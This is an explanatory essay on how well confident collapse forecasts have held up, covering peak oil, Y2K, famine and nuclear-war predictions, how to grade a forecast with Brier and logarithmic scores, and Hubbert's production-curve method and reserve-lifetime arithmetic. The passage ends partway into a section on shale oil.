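# The track record of confident collapse forecasts: oil exhaustion, infrastructure breakdown and nuclear war

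## What was predicted, and how a forecast is judged

A collapse forecast is a claim that something a society depends on, such as fuel, food, machinery or peace, will fail within a certain time. People have made such claims since ancient times, but they made an unusual number in the half-century after 1950, and many came from scientists, economists and strategists who gave dates. They fall into three groups. Some forecasters expected a growing population and economy to exhaust its oil, metals or food. Others expected a technical system that everyone relied on to break down. A third group expected states with nuclear weapons to eventually use them. Most of the dates have passed without the disaster, and people now cite the failures as a reason to distrust any new warning. Whether the failures justify that distrust depends on what each forecaster claimed and how confidently.

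Seven claims, in order of date, give the range:

- 1956: M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, predicted that American oil output would top out in the late 1960s, as the energy scholar Vaclav Smil recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalypic Thinking*.
- 1960: C. P. Snow, the British novelist and former physicist, called it a "certainty" that several nuclear weapons would go off within ten years.
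- 1968: Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, announced that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, in a prologue quoted in Reason's *Civilization Is Doomed, Says Stanford Biologist Paul Ehrlich (Again)*.
- 1972: Meadows, Meadows and colleagues (1972), in *The Limits to Growth*, a report for an association called the Club of Rome, concluded that unchanged growth would reach the planet's limits within a hundred years.
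- 1974: A scientist told the public to expect, every four or five years, a nuclear explosion that would "kill a lot of people".
- 1979: A prominent political scientist declared that the world was moving ineluctably toward a third world war and that nothing could prevent it.
- 1998: Edward Yardeni, chief economist at Deutsche Bank Securities, put the chance of a serious recession caused by computers misreading the year 2000 at 70%, according to American Banker's *Deutsche Bank Economist Sees 70% Chance Year-2000 Glitch Will Cause* (1998).

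The political scientist John Mueller collects the nuclear statements in the preface to *Atomic Obsession* (2010) as evidence that fear of the bomb has far exceeded the danger.

### Forecasts, scenarios, warnings and possibilities

All seven are predictions in everyday speech, but the word covers several kinds of statement. A forecast is a claim that something will happen by a stated time, with a stated or implied probability. A scenario describes what would follow from given assumptions, without claiming that they will hold. A warning is meant to change what people do, and the person giving it usually hopes to be wrong. A statement of possibility is a claim only that something is neither certain nor ruled out. If the disaster doesn't happen, that counts against a forecast, but it may not count against a scenario and doesn't count against a statement of possibility.

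One text can contain several of these, so critics and defenders of the same book may be responding to different parts of it. *The Limits to Growth* is the standard example. In 1992 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, summarized its thesis as the claim that modern society would perish by the 1980s. The book's lead author, Donella Meadows (2012), replied in a column first written in 1995 that it made no "absolute predictions" and offered only "if, then" statements. She was right about the dates, since the book did not predict that society would perish in the 1980s or that oil would run out by the 1990s. *Notes on “The Limits to Growth” and surrounding material*, a blog post by a reader who went back to the original, concludes that both critics and sympathizers had misrepresented the book.

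Still, the tone that critics described is present in the original text. Meadows and colleagues wrote that their graphs were "prediction" only "in the most limited sense of the word", but some thirty pages later they wrote that growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest", assuming "no major change in the present system". This is a conditional forecast that claims certainty and sets a deadline. Nobody can judge it without knowing whether the condition held, and Meadows and colleagues did not specify what would count as a major change. It is unclear, for example, whether halving the world's fertility rate would qualify. Whether readers see a forecast or a scenario therefore depends on whether they take the assumption as a description of the world or as a thought experiment.

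In Ehrlich's case, by contrast, an unconditional prediction was later treated as a scenario. Paul and Anne Ehrlich conceded in 2009 that the book's scenarios were "way off, especially in their timing", in a passage that the encyclopedia entry *The Population Bomb* quotes. The book did contain imagined scenarios, but the sentence that made it famous was an unconditional prediction.

Warnings are hard to judge for a different reason. Meadows and colleagues opened their introduction with a 1969 statement by U Thant, then Secretary-General of the United Nations, that member states had "perhaps ten years left" to start a global partnership on the arms race, population and the environment. Otherwise, he feared, the problems would grow beyond control. He set a deadline for acting but gave no date for the disaster, so an observer in 1979 could not tell whether the problems were already beyond control.

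People can read the word "possible" in a forecast as meaning very different odds, as Sherman Kent found at the CIA. In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, he recalled an official estimate from March 1951 that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". When a State Department planner asked him what odds the phrase meant, Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This jolted the planner, who had assumed the odds were far lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

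Kent's remedy was a small table that tied words to numbers. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take 6 points, "probable" 75%, give or take 12, and "probably not" 30%, give or take 10. He wanted analysts to use "possible" only when they could give no odds, and never with a modifier in front of it. Colleagues he called the "poets" resisted, and he gave up on an agreed vocabulary. A survey by David Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, supported Kent's worry, as analysts broadly agreed on "probable" and its near equivalents but disagreed about much of the rest. According to *Review War and Chance*, an essay on the CIA's website, American intelligence estimates now routinely include such a lexicon, and a Canadian assessment office has experimented successfully with plain numbers.

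### What makes a forecast gradable

Grading a forecast requires a defined event, a deadline and a probability. Forecasting researchers check the event's definition with the clairvoyance test, which requires that someone who could see the future be able to answer the question without asking what it means. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his co-authors tried to meet that standard when they collected long-range forecasts in 1988 and 1997. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, describes how they defined the events. The question about new nuclear powers required an official declaration backed by at least one verifiable test explosion. The question about nuclear war required use in combat against a military or civilian target, and excluded a warning shot. They still had to deal afterwards with disputes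 about when an undeclared nuclear power had in effect declared itself.

Of the seven claims above, Yardeni's comes closest to passing. He gave a probability, compared the slump to that of 1973–74 or worse, and said that the American economy could shrink by 5% over 12 to 24 months from late 1999. The United States did enter a mild recession in March 2001, inside that window, but for reasons unrelated to computer clocks. A grader who had defined the event only as "a recession" would have had to mark the forecast correct, so the definition should include the cause and severity.

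Hubbert's American forecast has a similar complication. Output peaked in 1970, close to the date he predicted, but almost 20% above the level he predicted. Whether he was right depends on whether he was forecasting a date or a quantity.

Stronger language often makes a claim harder to grade. A forecaster who calls an event "inevitable" without giving a deadline sounds bolder than one who says "70% by the end of 2001", but risks much less. The 1979 political scientist's claim that war is coming ineluctably implies a probability of 100%, but no amount of peace can contradict it because it has no deadline. Mueller also cites a CIA director who held, before China had the bomb, that nuclear war would become "almost inevitable" once it did. China tested its first weapon in 1964, but the forecast had no deadline for the war. "Within a generation" is barely better, because a generation may be twenty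 years or thirty-five. A forecast made in 1960 could expire in 1980 or in 1995, and the forecaster can choose which after the fact.

### Calibration and the Brier score

We can judge forecasts that give probabilities by their calibration, which is how closely those probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the things a well-calibrated person calls 70% likely, about 70% occur. Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, checked 85 rain forecasts in this way for the United States Weather Bureau. It rained 7% of the time when forecasters gave less than a 20% chance of rain, but only half the time when they gave 80% or more. The forecasters could tell wetter occasions from drier ones, but they greatly overestimated the chance of rain when they thought it very likely.

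Brier also proposed the score that now bears his name. In the version most researchers use, it is the squared gap between the stated probability *f* and the outcome *x*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (*f* − *x*)²

A lower Brier score is better. (Brier's own version added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2.) A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and 0.9² = 0.81 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time, so 0.25 is a natural baseline for a forecaster who contributes nothing. The wording of Kent's Yugoslav estimate was so vague that one colleague meant 20% by it and another meant 80%. No invasion came in 1951, so the first would have scored 0.04 and the second 0.64.

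The squaring has a purpose. Suppose the true chance of an event is *p*. A forecaster who says *f* can expect an average score of

(*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The second term reflects the uncertainty of the world, and the forecaster can't change it. The first term is zero only when *f* equals *p*, so forecasters do best by stating what they honestly believe. Brier remarked that a forecaster who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them was "fooling nobody but himself". If the true chance is 70%, for example, the average penalty is 0.21 for a forecast of 70% and 0.30 for a forecast of 100%.

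Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. In Brier's example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. A forecaster who said 30% every time would be perfectly calibrated and would score 0.21, but would not have distinguished the rainy occasions from the dry ones. The actual forecasts, which separated likely rain from unlikely, scored better, at about 0.10 on the same scale.

Tetlock and colleagues recommend a harsher rule for catastrophes, the logarithmic score, because it heavily penalizes anyone who dismissed as practically impossible something that then happened. If *f* is the forecast probability, the penalty is −ln(*f*) when the event occurs and −ln(1 − *f*) when it doesn't. An 80% forecast of an event that doesn't occur therefore gets a penalty of 1.61, and the penalty grows without limit as a wrong forecast approaches certainty.

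### Four verdicts, and what a single miss proves

A score records that a forecast missed. It leaves open why, and the reasons differ enough to need separate names.

A forecast is judged "wrong event" if the process the forecaster described did not take place, and "right event, wrong date" if it did, but earlier or later than predicted. Defenders readily choose the second verdict, which is more flattering. When Ehrlich died in March 2026, the New York Times obituary called his forecasts "premature". *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026), an opinion piece from the Genetic Literacy Project, objected that large famines killed 29.7 million people in the 1960s and 1.1 million in the 2010s, when the population was more than twice as large. China's great famine of 1959–61 inflates the earlier figure, but the objection is sound, because a premature forecast is one whose event happens later,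 and half a century later mass starvation had become rarer. Anyone who says "wrong date" before the event has happened is making a new forecast that it will.

"Averted by action" means that the danger was real and people removed it, perhaps because of the warning. Ehrlich ruled out this defense in advance by writing that the famines would come "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Yardeni left it open by saying he still hoped that a "cooperative global crash program" would reduce the damage. That was honest, but it means that a quiet New Year alone can't show whether people prevented a disaster or there was never going to be one. A defender who claims this verdict has to show what people repaired, and that things went worse, or would have, where they made no repairs.

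The last verdict, "still undecided", applies to the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* (1972), whose own hundred-year horizon runs to 2072. The book's web page states that the message "still holds today" and gives a horizon of 2100. Tetlock and colleagues also have forecasts of nuclear war, collected in 1997, that nobody can fully grade before 2097. Other forecasts may stay undecided for only a few months. Early in 2000, Investment Executive's *Economists are euphoric about prospects for 2000* reported that most economists had dismissed the computer problem, while Yardeni and a few others still expected it to disrupt supply chains and cause a recession. The period Yardeni's forecast covered had not yet ended.

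How much a miss counts against a forecaster depends mostly on the stated probability. Yardeni's 70% gets a Brier score of 0.49, which looks poor, but even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 70% will miss three times in ten. A skeptic who put the chance at 5% gave the uneventful outcome a probability of 0.95, while Yardeni gave it 0.30, so the result favors the skeptic by about three to one. That is mild evidence, and a few good forecasts elsewhere would outweigh it. If Yardeni had said 99%, the ratio would have been 95 to one. If he had said 100%, he would have ruled out what actually happened, and the claim would be refuted however good his other forecasts were.

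Repeated misses at 70% confidence are evidence that a forecaster is poorly calibrated. If the forecasts are independent, a calibrated forecaster has about a six in a million chance of missing ten in a row. But forecasts by ten geologists who fit the same curve to the same production figures are not independent, and are closer to one forecast than to ten.

Snow's ten years ended without the nuclear explosions he was sure would happen, which shows that he was wrong to be certain but not that the danger was small. If the true chance of a nuclear weapon going off in anger or by accident during the 1960s was 40%, the decade would still probably have passed without that happening.

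## How peak-oil dates were worked out from production curves

The simplest way to date the end of oil is to divide the known stock by yearly use. In 1909 David Day calculated that American oil would last 90 years at that year's rate, but only 25 if output kept growing (Brandt 2009, *Methods of forecasting future oil supply*, a review for the UK Energy Research Centre). Both figures assume that wells run at full flow until the last barrel and then stop. In practice, an oil region's output rises, peaks and declines over decades, so it is more useful to forecast the peak, as Hubbert became famous for doing.

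### Hubbert's drawing of 1956

*Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (Hubbert, 1956) began with two constraints that apply to any fixed stock. Output starts at zero and must eventually return to zero, and the area under a graph of annual output against time equals the total amount ever extracted. For oil, this total is called the ultimately recoverable resource, and a forecaster who knows it can rule out most curves.

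Hubbert estimated that the United States would produce 150 billion barrels of oil in total. He took an industry geologist's estimate of 110 billion for the land area, raised it to 130 billion because recovery methods had improved, and added 20 billion for the seabed. Each rectangle on his graph paper stood for 25 billion barrels, so the whole production curve could enclose six. Past output already filled slightly more than two. Because output was still rising and the long decline after the peak also had to fit in the remaining area, he found it "almost impossible" to draw a curve that did not peak at about 1965. Adding another 50 billion barrels, equivalent to eight East Texas oil fields, delayed the peak only to about 1970.

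For the world, Hubbert assumed a total of 1,250 billion barrels. This total allowed a wider range of possible curves, so he had to guess how high output would go. He chose two and a half times the production rate at the time, which put the peak at about 2000, and noted that a higher peak would come sooner and a lower one later.

### The logistic curve and the straight-line fit

Hubbert drew these curves by hand. He adopted an equation in 1959 and published its full derivation in 1980, as Brandt recounts. It is the logistic curve, which biologists had long used for populations that grow until they run out of room:

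*Q* = *U* / (1 + e^(−*a*(*t* − *T*)))

Here *Q* is cumulative output by year *t*, *U* is the ultimately recoverable resource, *T* is the peak year and *a* is the growth rate in the earliest years. *Q* climbs slowly, then steeply, then levels off just below *U*. Annual output *P* is the slope of this S-shaped curve, which works out as

*P* = *aQ*(1 − *Q*/*U*)

When little of the oil has been extracted, the bracket is close to 1 and output grows at the rate *a*. As *Q* approaches *U*, the bracket and output both shrink toward zero. Output over time therefore follows a symmetrical bell curve, which peaks at *aU*/4 when half the oil has been extracted. Other shapes, such as a Gaussian bell, a sine wave or a parabola, give similar results near the peak, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Learn strengths, weaknesses to understand Hubbert curve*.

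Hubbert never explained in detail why oil should follow this curve. Brandt reports a later argument based on discoveries. Geologists learn from each find where to look, so the rate of discovery rises in proportion to past finds. But each find also leaves less to discover, so the rate falls in proportion to the oil that remains. Multiplying the two effects gives a logistic curve. This argument supports a logistic curve for discoveries, but output also depends on prices, pipelines and politics. Another argument uses the central limit theorem, which says that the sum of many independent quantities tends toward a bell shape. Brandt rejects it because oil fields are not independent, since the same recessions and price shocks affect producers everywhere at once.

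The equation has a practical attraction, which is that a forecaster can use it to estimate *U* from output figures alone. Dividing both sides by *Q* gives

*P*/*Q* = *a* − (*a*/*U*)*Q*

If output follows the logistic curve, a plot of *P*/*Q* against *Q* is a straight line that meets the vertical axis at *a* and the horizontal axis at *U*.

Suppose that an imaginary region has produced 20 billion barrels and is pumping 1.2 billion a year, a ratio of 6%. Some years later it has produced 40 billion and is pumping 2 billion a year, a ratio of 5%. The ratio has fallen by one percentage point over 20 billion barrels. Extending the line back to *Q* = 0 gives *a* = 7%, and extending it forward to a ratio of zero gives *U* = 140 billion barrels. Output should therefore peak at 2.45 billion barrels a year, when the region has produced 70 billion. The waiting time from any point on the curve is

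*T* − *t* = ln((*U* − *Q*)/*Q*) / *a*

which here is ln(100/40)/0.07, or 13 years.

The answer is sensitive to small errors. If the second reading had been 2.08 billion barrels instead of 2, the line would be flatter, *U* would be 170 billion and the peak would be 17 years away. A 4% change in one year's output raises the estimate of the region's oil by 21% and delays the predicted peak by four years. Real fits use many years of data, which makes the line more stable, but the early points scatter widely and the forecaster has to judge when they have settled down.

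The equation closely reproduces Hubbert's drawing when applied to his own figures. By the end of 1955 the United States had produced 52.5 billion barrels, of which 2.42 billion, or 4.6%, were produced that year. If *U* is 150 billion barrels, *a* must be 7.1% and the peak comes 8.7 years later, in late 1964. If *U* is 200 billion, the peak comes in 1972.

### Why the date depends on growth

A third more oil bought Hubbert's America only about five extra years because consumption was growing exponentially. While output grows at a steady rate *k*, cumulative output grows at about the same rate, so after *t* years it has risen from *Q*₀ to *Q*₀e^(*kt*). The peak comes when this reaches half the total:

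*t* = ln(*U*/2*Q*₀) / *k*

Doubling the amount of oil, *U*, delays the peak by ln 2/*k* years, where *k* is the annual growth rate of production. The delay is the same whatever the initial value of *U*. World output had been growing at 7% a year, which gives a delay of 0.693/0.07, or about 10 years. At 2% growth, the delay is 35 years.

Many forecasters of the 1950s got the date of the American peak roughly right. Brandt lists seven papers from that decade, including Hubbert's, with peak dates between 1960 and 1973. Analysts at Chase Manhattan Bank published a curve peaking in 1970 a month before Hubbert presented his. The forecasters' assumed totals ranged from 100 to 200 billion barrels, but when production is growing fast, doubling the total delays the peak by only about a decade, which helps to explain why their dates were so close. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that anyone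 knew how much oil there was. Every total they gave was too low, since the United States had produced 239 billion barrels by the end of 2021, according to Deming (2023) in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*.

After 1973, forecasters of the world peak could no longer rely on oil use doubling every decade. Arab producers cut supply that autumn, the price quadrupled, and growth in oil use slowed sharply. Hubbert (1973), in *Survey of World Energy Resources*, still expected a world peak at about 2000. He later forecast a peak in about 1995, at 40 billion barrels a year out of a total of 2,000 billion, according to *M. King Hubbert, "Peak Oil," and U.S. Energy Policy*. Output was 21.7 billion barrels in 1977, so it needed to grow by 3.4% a year to reach 40 billion by 1995. It grew by about 1% a year over the next four decades.

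Slower growth affected the dates in two ways. First, the world took longer to use up half of any given total. Using the straight-line fit and a total of roughly 2,000 billion barrels, the Princeton geologist Kenneth Deffeyes calculated that the halfway point came in December 2005, ten years after Hubbert's date. Second, errors in the total now shifted the peak date much further. *Forecasting the limits to the availability and diversity of global conventional oil* (Hallock, Wu and colleagues, 2014) reexamined forecasts from 2004 that assumed totals between 1,900 and 3,900 billion barrels and demand growth of about 1.5% or 3%. The forecast peaks ranged from 2004 to 2053. The formula above gives a similar spread, of 24 years at 3% growth and 48 years at 1.5%.

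### The dates and what happened

Hubbert's forecast for the United States was the method's great success. Annual output peaked in 1970 at 3.5 billion barrels and fell to 1.8 billion by 2008. It then rose again as companies learned to extract oil from shale, and passed the 1970 record in 2018.

No predicted date for a world peak has been as accurate. Colin Campbell, an oil geologist, predicted a peak in 1989, then 2004, then 2010, and raised his estimate of total recoverable oil from 1,575 billion barrels in 1989 to 1,950 billion in 2002. In 1998 he and Jean Laherrère, another oil geologist, published "The End of Cheap Oil" in Scientific American, which revived the subject. They took official reserve figures, corrected those they distrusted, and added likely discoveries. According to the summary in Dittmar (2016), *Regional Oil Extraction and Consumption*, they expected crude output to peak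 at about 71 million barrels a day around 2005 and fall to about 60 million by 2015. In 2007 the Energy Watch Group, a German research group, announced that world output had peaked in 2006 and would fall by several percent a year.

Deffeyes made the most precise forecasts. In 2001 he wrote that nothing plausible could postpone the peak until 2009. He later predicted the exact day, which was Thanksgiving 2005 according to Smil in IEEE Spectrum, or December 16, 2005 according to Resilience's *M. King Hubbert’s Lower 48 Prediction Revisited*. In the imaginary region above, a 4% error in one year's output moved the peak by four years, so no fit of this kind could support a forecast precise to the day.

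| Forecast | Assumed total (billion barrels) | Predicted peak | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubbert 1956, United States | 150 or 200 | About 1965 or 1970 | Peak in 1970; new record in 2018 |
| Hubbert 1956, world | 1,250 | About 2000, at 12.5 billion barrels a year | Output passed that level in 1967 and kept rising |
| Hubbert, 1970s, world | 2,000 | About 1995, at 40 billion barrels a year | No peak in 1995; output still below 40 billion in 2018 |
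| Campbell 1989, world | 1,575 | 1989 | No peak |
| Campbell and Laherrère 1998, world crude | – | About 2005, then a fall of 2–3% a year | Conventional crude leveled off; total output rose |
| Deffeyes 2001, world | 2,120 | 2005, or 2003 to 2006 | Output in 2018 nearly 14% above 2005 |
| Campbell, later dates, world | 1,950 (in 2002) | 2004, then 2010 | No peak in total output |
| Energy Watch Group 2007, world | – | 2006, then a fall of several percent a year | New records in most years to 2018 |

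American crude output in 2024 was about 13.2 million barrels a day, or 4.8 billion over the year. That is more than a third above the 1970 peak. Under Hubbert's curve, output would have been near the end of its decline by then.

### Tests of the method

Famous forecasts may be unrepresentative, so researchers have also tested the curves on many regions at once. In a 2007 study that he describes in his review, Brandt fitted six simple curves to 139 production histories, from American states to groups of countries. The curves were a Gaussian bell, a pair of straight lines, and an exponential rise and fall, each in symmetrical and asymmetrical versions. He compared them using Akaike's information criterion, which favors a close fit with few parameters.

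Only 16 of the 139 histories matched none of the six shapes, so output does usually rise to a peak and fall. But the bell curve came out ahead only among the symmetrical curves, where it fitted best in 59 regions, against 26 each for the other two. Once Brandt allowed lopsided curves, the lopsided exponential fitted best most often, in 25 regions. In 67 of the 74 regions past their peak, output fell more slowly than it had risen. Average rates, weighted by output, were about 6% a year on the way up and 2% on the way down. A symmetrical curve therefore tends to exaggerate the decline, as Hubbert's did. Smil calculates that American output in 2000 was 2.3 times what the 1956 curve implied.

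The rule that output peaks at the halfway point has mixed support. One study of 18 countries past their peak found that decline began, on average, when 54% of the estimated total had been extracted. In another count, covering 55 countries, the average peak came at 25%. These percentages depend heavily on the estimated total, and raising that estimate later lowers them.

Brandt's 2007 test measured how well curves fit past production, which is easier than predicting. He also reports cases in which a curve that fitted well gave a useless forecast. In 1981 a statistician, John Wiorkowski, fitted two flexible curves to cumulative output. They fitted almost equally well but implied very different totals for eventual production. An unconstrained logistic curve fitted to world output before 1970 gives a total of 2,570 trillion barrels, about a thousand times any serious estimate. In 1993 two analysts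 fitted a bell-like curve to British output and forecast between 15 and 70 million tonnes for the year 2000. Actual output was above 130 million tonnes. The forecast was too low because they had fitted the curve to a temporary dip as if it were the final decline. Brandt concludes that simple curves can probably identify the decade of a peak, but not the year, if the total is right.

Hallock and colleagues compared the forecasts they had published in 2004, with slightly updated starting figures, against actual oil output from 2002 to 2012. Their model covered 46 countries that supplied 99% of the world's crude in 2001. It assumed that each country's output would grow to meet demand until half of its oil was gone, or 60% in some runs, and then decline. They ran 36 scenarios, which combined three estimates of total oil, two rates of demand growth, the two turning points and three caps on the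 yearly growth of output.

Only scenarios with the lowest total, 1,900 billion barrels, stayed close to actual conventional output. The best of them was within 0.6% of it in 2012, while the best scenario with the middle total was 20% too high. The lowest total also gave the closest match in 30 of the 46 countries. This is the strongest quantitative evidence in the method's favor, but the researchers could identify the best scenario only afterwards, and some others with the same low total were far off. One that let national output grow by up to 15% a year overshot by about 40%. The result supports a low total combined with slow growth, for oil as Hallock and colleagues defined it.

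*Global Oil Depletion* (Sorrell, Speirs and colleagues, 2009), the largest review of the evidence, took a middle position. The UK Energy Research Centre team examined more than 500 studies, along with industry databases and rival forecasts of world supply. They judged a peak in conventional oil likely before 2030 and saw a "significant risk" of one before 2020. They described the assumptions behind forecasts of a peak after 2030 as "at best optimistic and at worst implausible" (quoted in The Ecologist, *Peak oil before 2020 a 'significant risk', say experts*). The 2030 deadline has not yet passed. The warning about 2020 can't be scored because it gave no probability, and whether a peak occurred by then depends on what counts as conventional oil.

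### Which oil counts

Defenders of peak oil correctly say that the forecasts were about conventional oil, which flows from ordinary wells, and that its production stopped growing in about 2005. Critics are also right that production of all the liquids that refineries and drivers use kept growing.

"Conventional" oil has no settled definition. Hallock and colleagues used two. The narrower one excludes heavy oil, oil from beneath more than 500 meters of water and most polar oil. The broader one, from the United States Geological Survey, includes oil in any distinct underground reservoir, at any water depth, but excludes Canada's tar sands, Venezuela's extra-heavy oil and American shale. Output peaked in 2005 under both definitions but then declined more slowly under the broader one. Dittmar, who subtracted only North American shale oil and tar sands from total crude, found a plateau of about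 72 million barrels a day from 2005 to 2014, with no clear decline.

Dittmar also compared two sets of forecasts for 2015 with output in 2014, the latest year for which he had figures. One set came from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises the governments of industrialized countries and projected output mainly from expected demand. The other came from the Association for the Study of Peak Oil and Gas (ASPO), which Campbell helped to found.

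| Million barrels a day | Actual, 2014 | IEA 2001 | IEA 2006 | ASPO 2002 | ASPO 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All liquids | 93 | 105 | 99 | 75 | 85 |
| Conventional oil | 71 | 86 | 80 | 61.5 | 66 |

The IEA's forecasts were always too high and ASPO's always too low. ASPO came closer on conventional oil and the IEA on all liquids. ASPO's 2002 forecast for western Europe, 2.8 million barrels a day, was exactly right, but its forecast for Russia, 5.5 million, was little more than half the actual 10.1 million. Dittmar suggests that such failures may be due more to poor public figures for reserves than to the method.

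Restricting a forecast to conventional oil is fair if the forecaster does so beforehand. Hubbert did this in 1956, when he based his totals on crude that existing methods could extract and counted oil shale and tar sands separately. Hallock and colleagues likewise took their narrower definition, with one change for Alaska, from work published in 2002. They also answered the objection that producers had chosen not to pump more. The price of oil more than tripled over the period, which should have led producers to pump any conventional oil that was easy to extract.

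But restricting a forecast to conventional oil also limits what it can show. Whether there will be enough fuel depends on the total supply of all liquids, so a plateau in one category cannot justify a prediction of general shortage. The forecast can also become circular. If a new technique raises output and analysts then classify the extra oil as unconventional, the conventional curve can peak on schedule whatever happens to total supply.

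### The case for the warning, and the replies

Ugo Bardi, a chemist who belonged to ASPO's scientific committee, accepts that the forecast dates for the world peak were wrong and that the forecasters misjudged unconventional oil. But in *Peak Oil, 20 Years Later* (2018), he argues that they gave a "valuable warning" and that the data never justified dismissing them. He thinks people rejected the idea because it clashed with their belief in endless growth. He has a point about prices. In 2001 the IEA assumed that oil would stay below $30 a barrel while output grew by about 2% a year to 2020, but by 2008 the price was about $100. Campbell and Laherrère had announced the end of cheap oil in 1998. ASPO's production forecasts were less accurate, however. Its 2002 figures for liquid fuel in 2015 were a fifth below what the world was already producing in 2014.

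Smil points out in IEEE Spectrum that world oil output set a new record every year from 2005 to 2018 except 2007 and 2009. His figures count oil of every kind, so they refute the claim that total supply had peaked but are consistent with the plateau in conventional oil.

Deming argues that the method was unsound from the start, and that Hubbert's own 1956 examples showed it. Ohio's output had peaked in the 1890s and slowly declined, but Illinois had two peaks. The second, in 1940, was about four times as high as the first because geologists had begun to use the seismograph in 1937. A single curve fitted to Illinois output before then would have missed most of the state's oil. Hubbert acknowledged that a curve might have "one or several maxima" but drew the American and world curves with one. In 2019 even Ohio produced more oil than at its 1890s peak. Deming adds that a bell-shaped curve need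 not indicate exhaustion. Output of Pennsylvania anthracite, a hard coal, followed one closely because demand fell while there was still coal in the ground.

A forecaster who fits one curve cannot tell whether another will follow. Laherrère argued in 1999 that the sum of at most four curves could describe almost any country's output. Adding curves improves the match with past output but still doesn't show whether another curve will follow. Michael Lynch, an energy economist whom Brandt quotes, objects that "not knowing whether any given peak is the final one" makes the predictions useless. Deming also puts some of the blame on Hubbert's early enthusiasm for Technocracy, a 1930s movement for rule by engineers. That may explain why scarcity seemed plausible to Hubbert, but it doesn't affect whether the curve works, and the Chase Manhattan analysts reached the same date.

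Lynch also criticized Campbell and Laherrère in Oil & Gas Journal's *Petroleum resources pessimism debunked in Hubbert model and Hubbert modelers' assessment*. He argued that they relied on a private database, so other researchers could hardly reproduce or check their work, and that they gave no evidence that a region's output should follow a bell curve.

His most basic criticism, which he made with the economist Morris Adelman in 1997, concerns *U*. They argued that the forecasters were wrong to treat the total as "a fixed amount, rather than a dynamic variable", as well as to underestimate it. The amount of oil in the ground is fixed, but how much people eventually extract depends on what they will pay and what engineers learn to do. Adelman described the industry as a "tug-of-war between depletion and knowledge". The logistic equation includes depletion in the term 1 − *Q*/*U*, but it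 holds *U* constant, so it leaves out any later gain in knowledge that would raise the total.

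## How prices, new reserves and substitutes postponed exhaustion

Forecasters of metals and food also assumed that the available stock was fixed, as Hubbert's successors did with oil. The clearest case is a table in *The Limits to Growth*, where Meadows and colleagues calculated how many years each of nineteen minerals and fuels would last. The calculation needs only reserves, yearly use and a growth rate, so it is easy to see which of these inputs turned out to be wrong.

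### The reserve-lifetime calculation

If known reserves are *R* and the world uses *C* a year, the reserves last *s* = *R*/*C* years at constant use. Meadows and colleagues called this number the static index. They listed known reserves of 455 billion barrels of oil, which gave a static index of 31 years.

But oil use was growing. If use grows at a steady rate *r*, total use over the next *t* years is

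*C*(e^(*rt*) − 1)/*r*

The reserves run out when this equals *R*, which is the same as *sC*. Solving for *t* gives the lifetime under growth:

*t* = ln(*rs* + 1) / *r*

For oil, *r* was 3.9%, so *rs* + 1 is 0.039 × 31 + 1, or 2.21. The natural logarithm of 2.21 is 0.79, and dividing by 0.039 gives a lifetime of 20 years. To allow for future discoveries, Meadows and colleagues repeated the calculation with five times the known reserves. That raises *s* to 155 years but the lifetime to only 50 years, two and a half times as long.

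| Resource | Growth in use, % a year | Years at constant use | Years at growing use | Years with five times the reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 4.1 | 11 | 9 | 29 |
| Tin | 1.1 | 17 | 15 | 61 |
| Oil | 3.9 | 31 | 20 | 50 |
| Copper | 4.6 | 36 | 21 | 48 |
| Chromium | 2.6 | 420 | 95 | 154 |

Counting from 1970, even the lifetimes that assumed five times the known reserves had expired by the end of 2020 for seven of the nineteen resources, but the world still extracts all seven: gold, mercury, silver, copper, natural gas, oil and zinc.

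The arithmetic is right, so the inputs must have been wrong. One wrong input was the growth rate, since oil use grew by only about 1% a year in the four decades after 1977. But even at 1% growth, the formula gives the 1970 reserves just 27 years, which moves their end only from about 1990 to about 1997.

The bigger error was to treat the reserves as all the oil there was. At the 1977 rate of 21.7 billion barrels a year, the world would pump 455 billion barrels in 21 years. Yet after thirty years of pumping, the static index, which is the number of years reserves would last at current consumption, had risen. According to a French commentary on Meadows and colleagues, the reserves that oil companies declared in 2000 equaled about 40 years of consumption.

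### Reserves as an inventory

Reserves are the known part of a resource that companies can extract profitably at present prices and with present technology. Exploration costs money now, while a dollar of profit in thirty years is worth only 13 cents today at a 7% interest rate. Companies therefore have little reason to prove more than a few decades' supply, so a static index of 30 or 40 years reflects their planning more than geology.

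Reserves grow when geologists find new deposits, engineers learn to get more out of old ones, or higher prices make known but expensive deposits worth extracting. Some of the reported growth in oil reserves may not be real, since several members of the OPEC cartel sharply raised their declared figures in the 1980s without reporting discoveries to match. Even so, the world has burned far more than 455 billion barrels of oil since 1970.

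Meadows and colleagues replied that exponential growth soon uses up any additions, as it did in Hubbert's calculations. In a more detailed model of a metal like chromium, doubling the reserves extended the period of use from 125 years to 145. But the argument depends on growth continuing. If consumption grew by 3.9% a year, five times the 1970 oil reserves would last 50 years, but at 1% they would last 94. High oil prices led companies to look for more oil and customers to use less, so the calculation's errors about reserves and consumption had partly the same cause.

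### Shale oil, from price to output

Shale oil, also called tight oil, is the largest recent addition to reserves. Geologists had long known that dense rock beneath Texas and North Dakota held oil. But the pores in this rock connect so poorly that an ordinary vertical well yields only a trickle, so for most of the twentieth century the oil was not worth the cost of a well.

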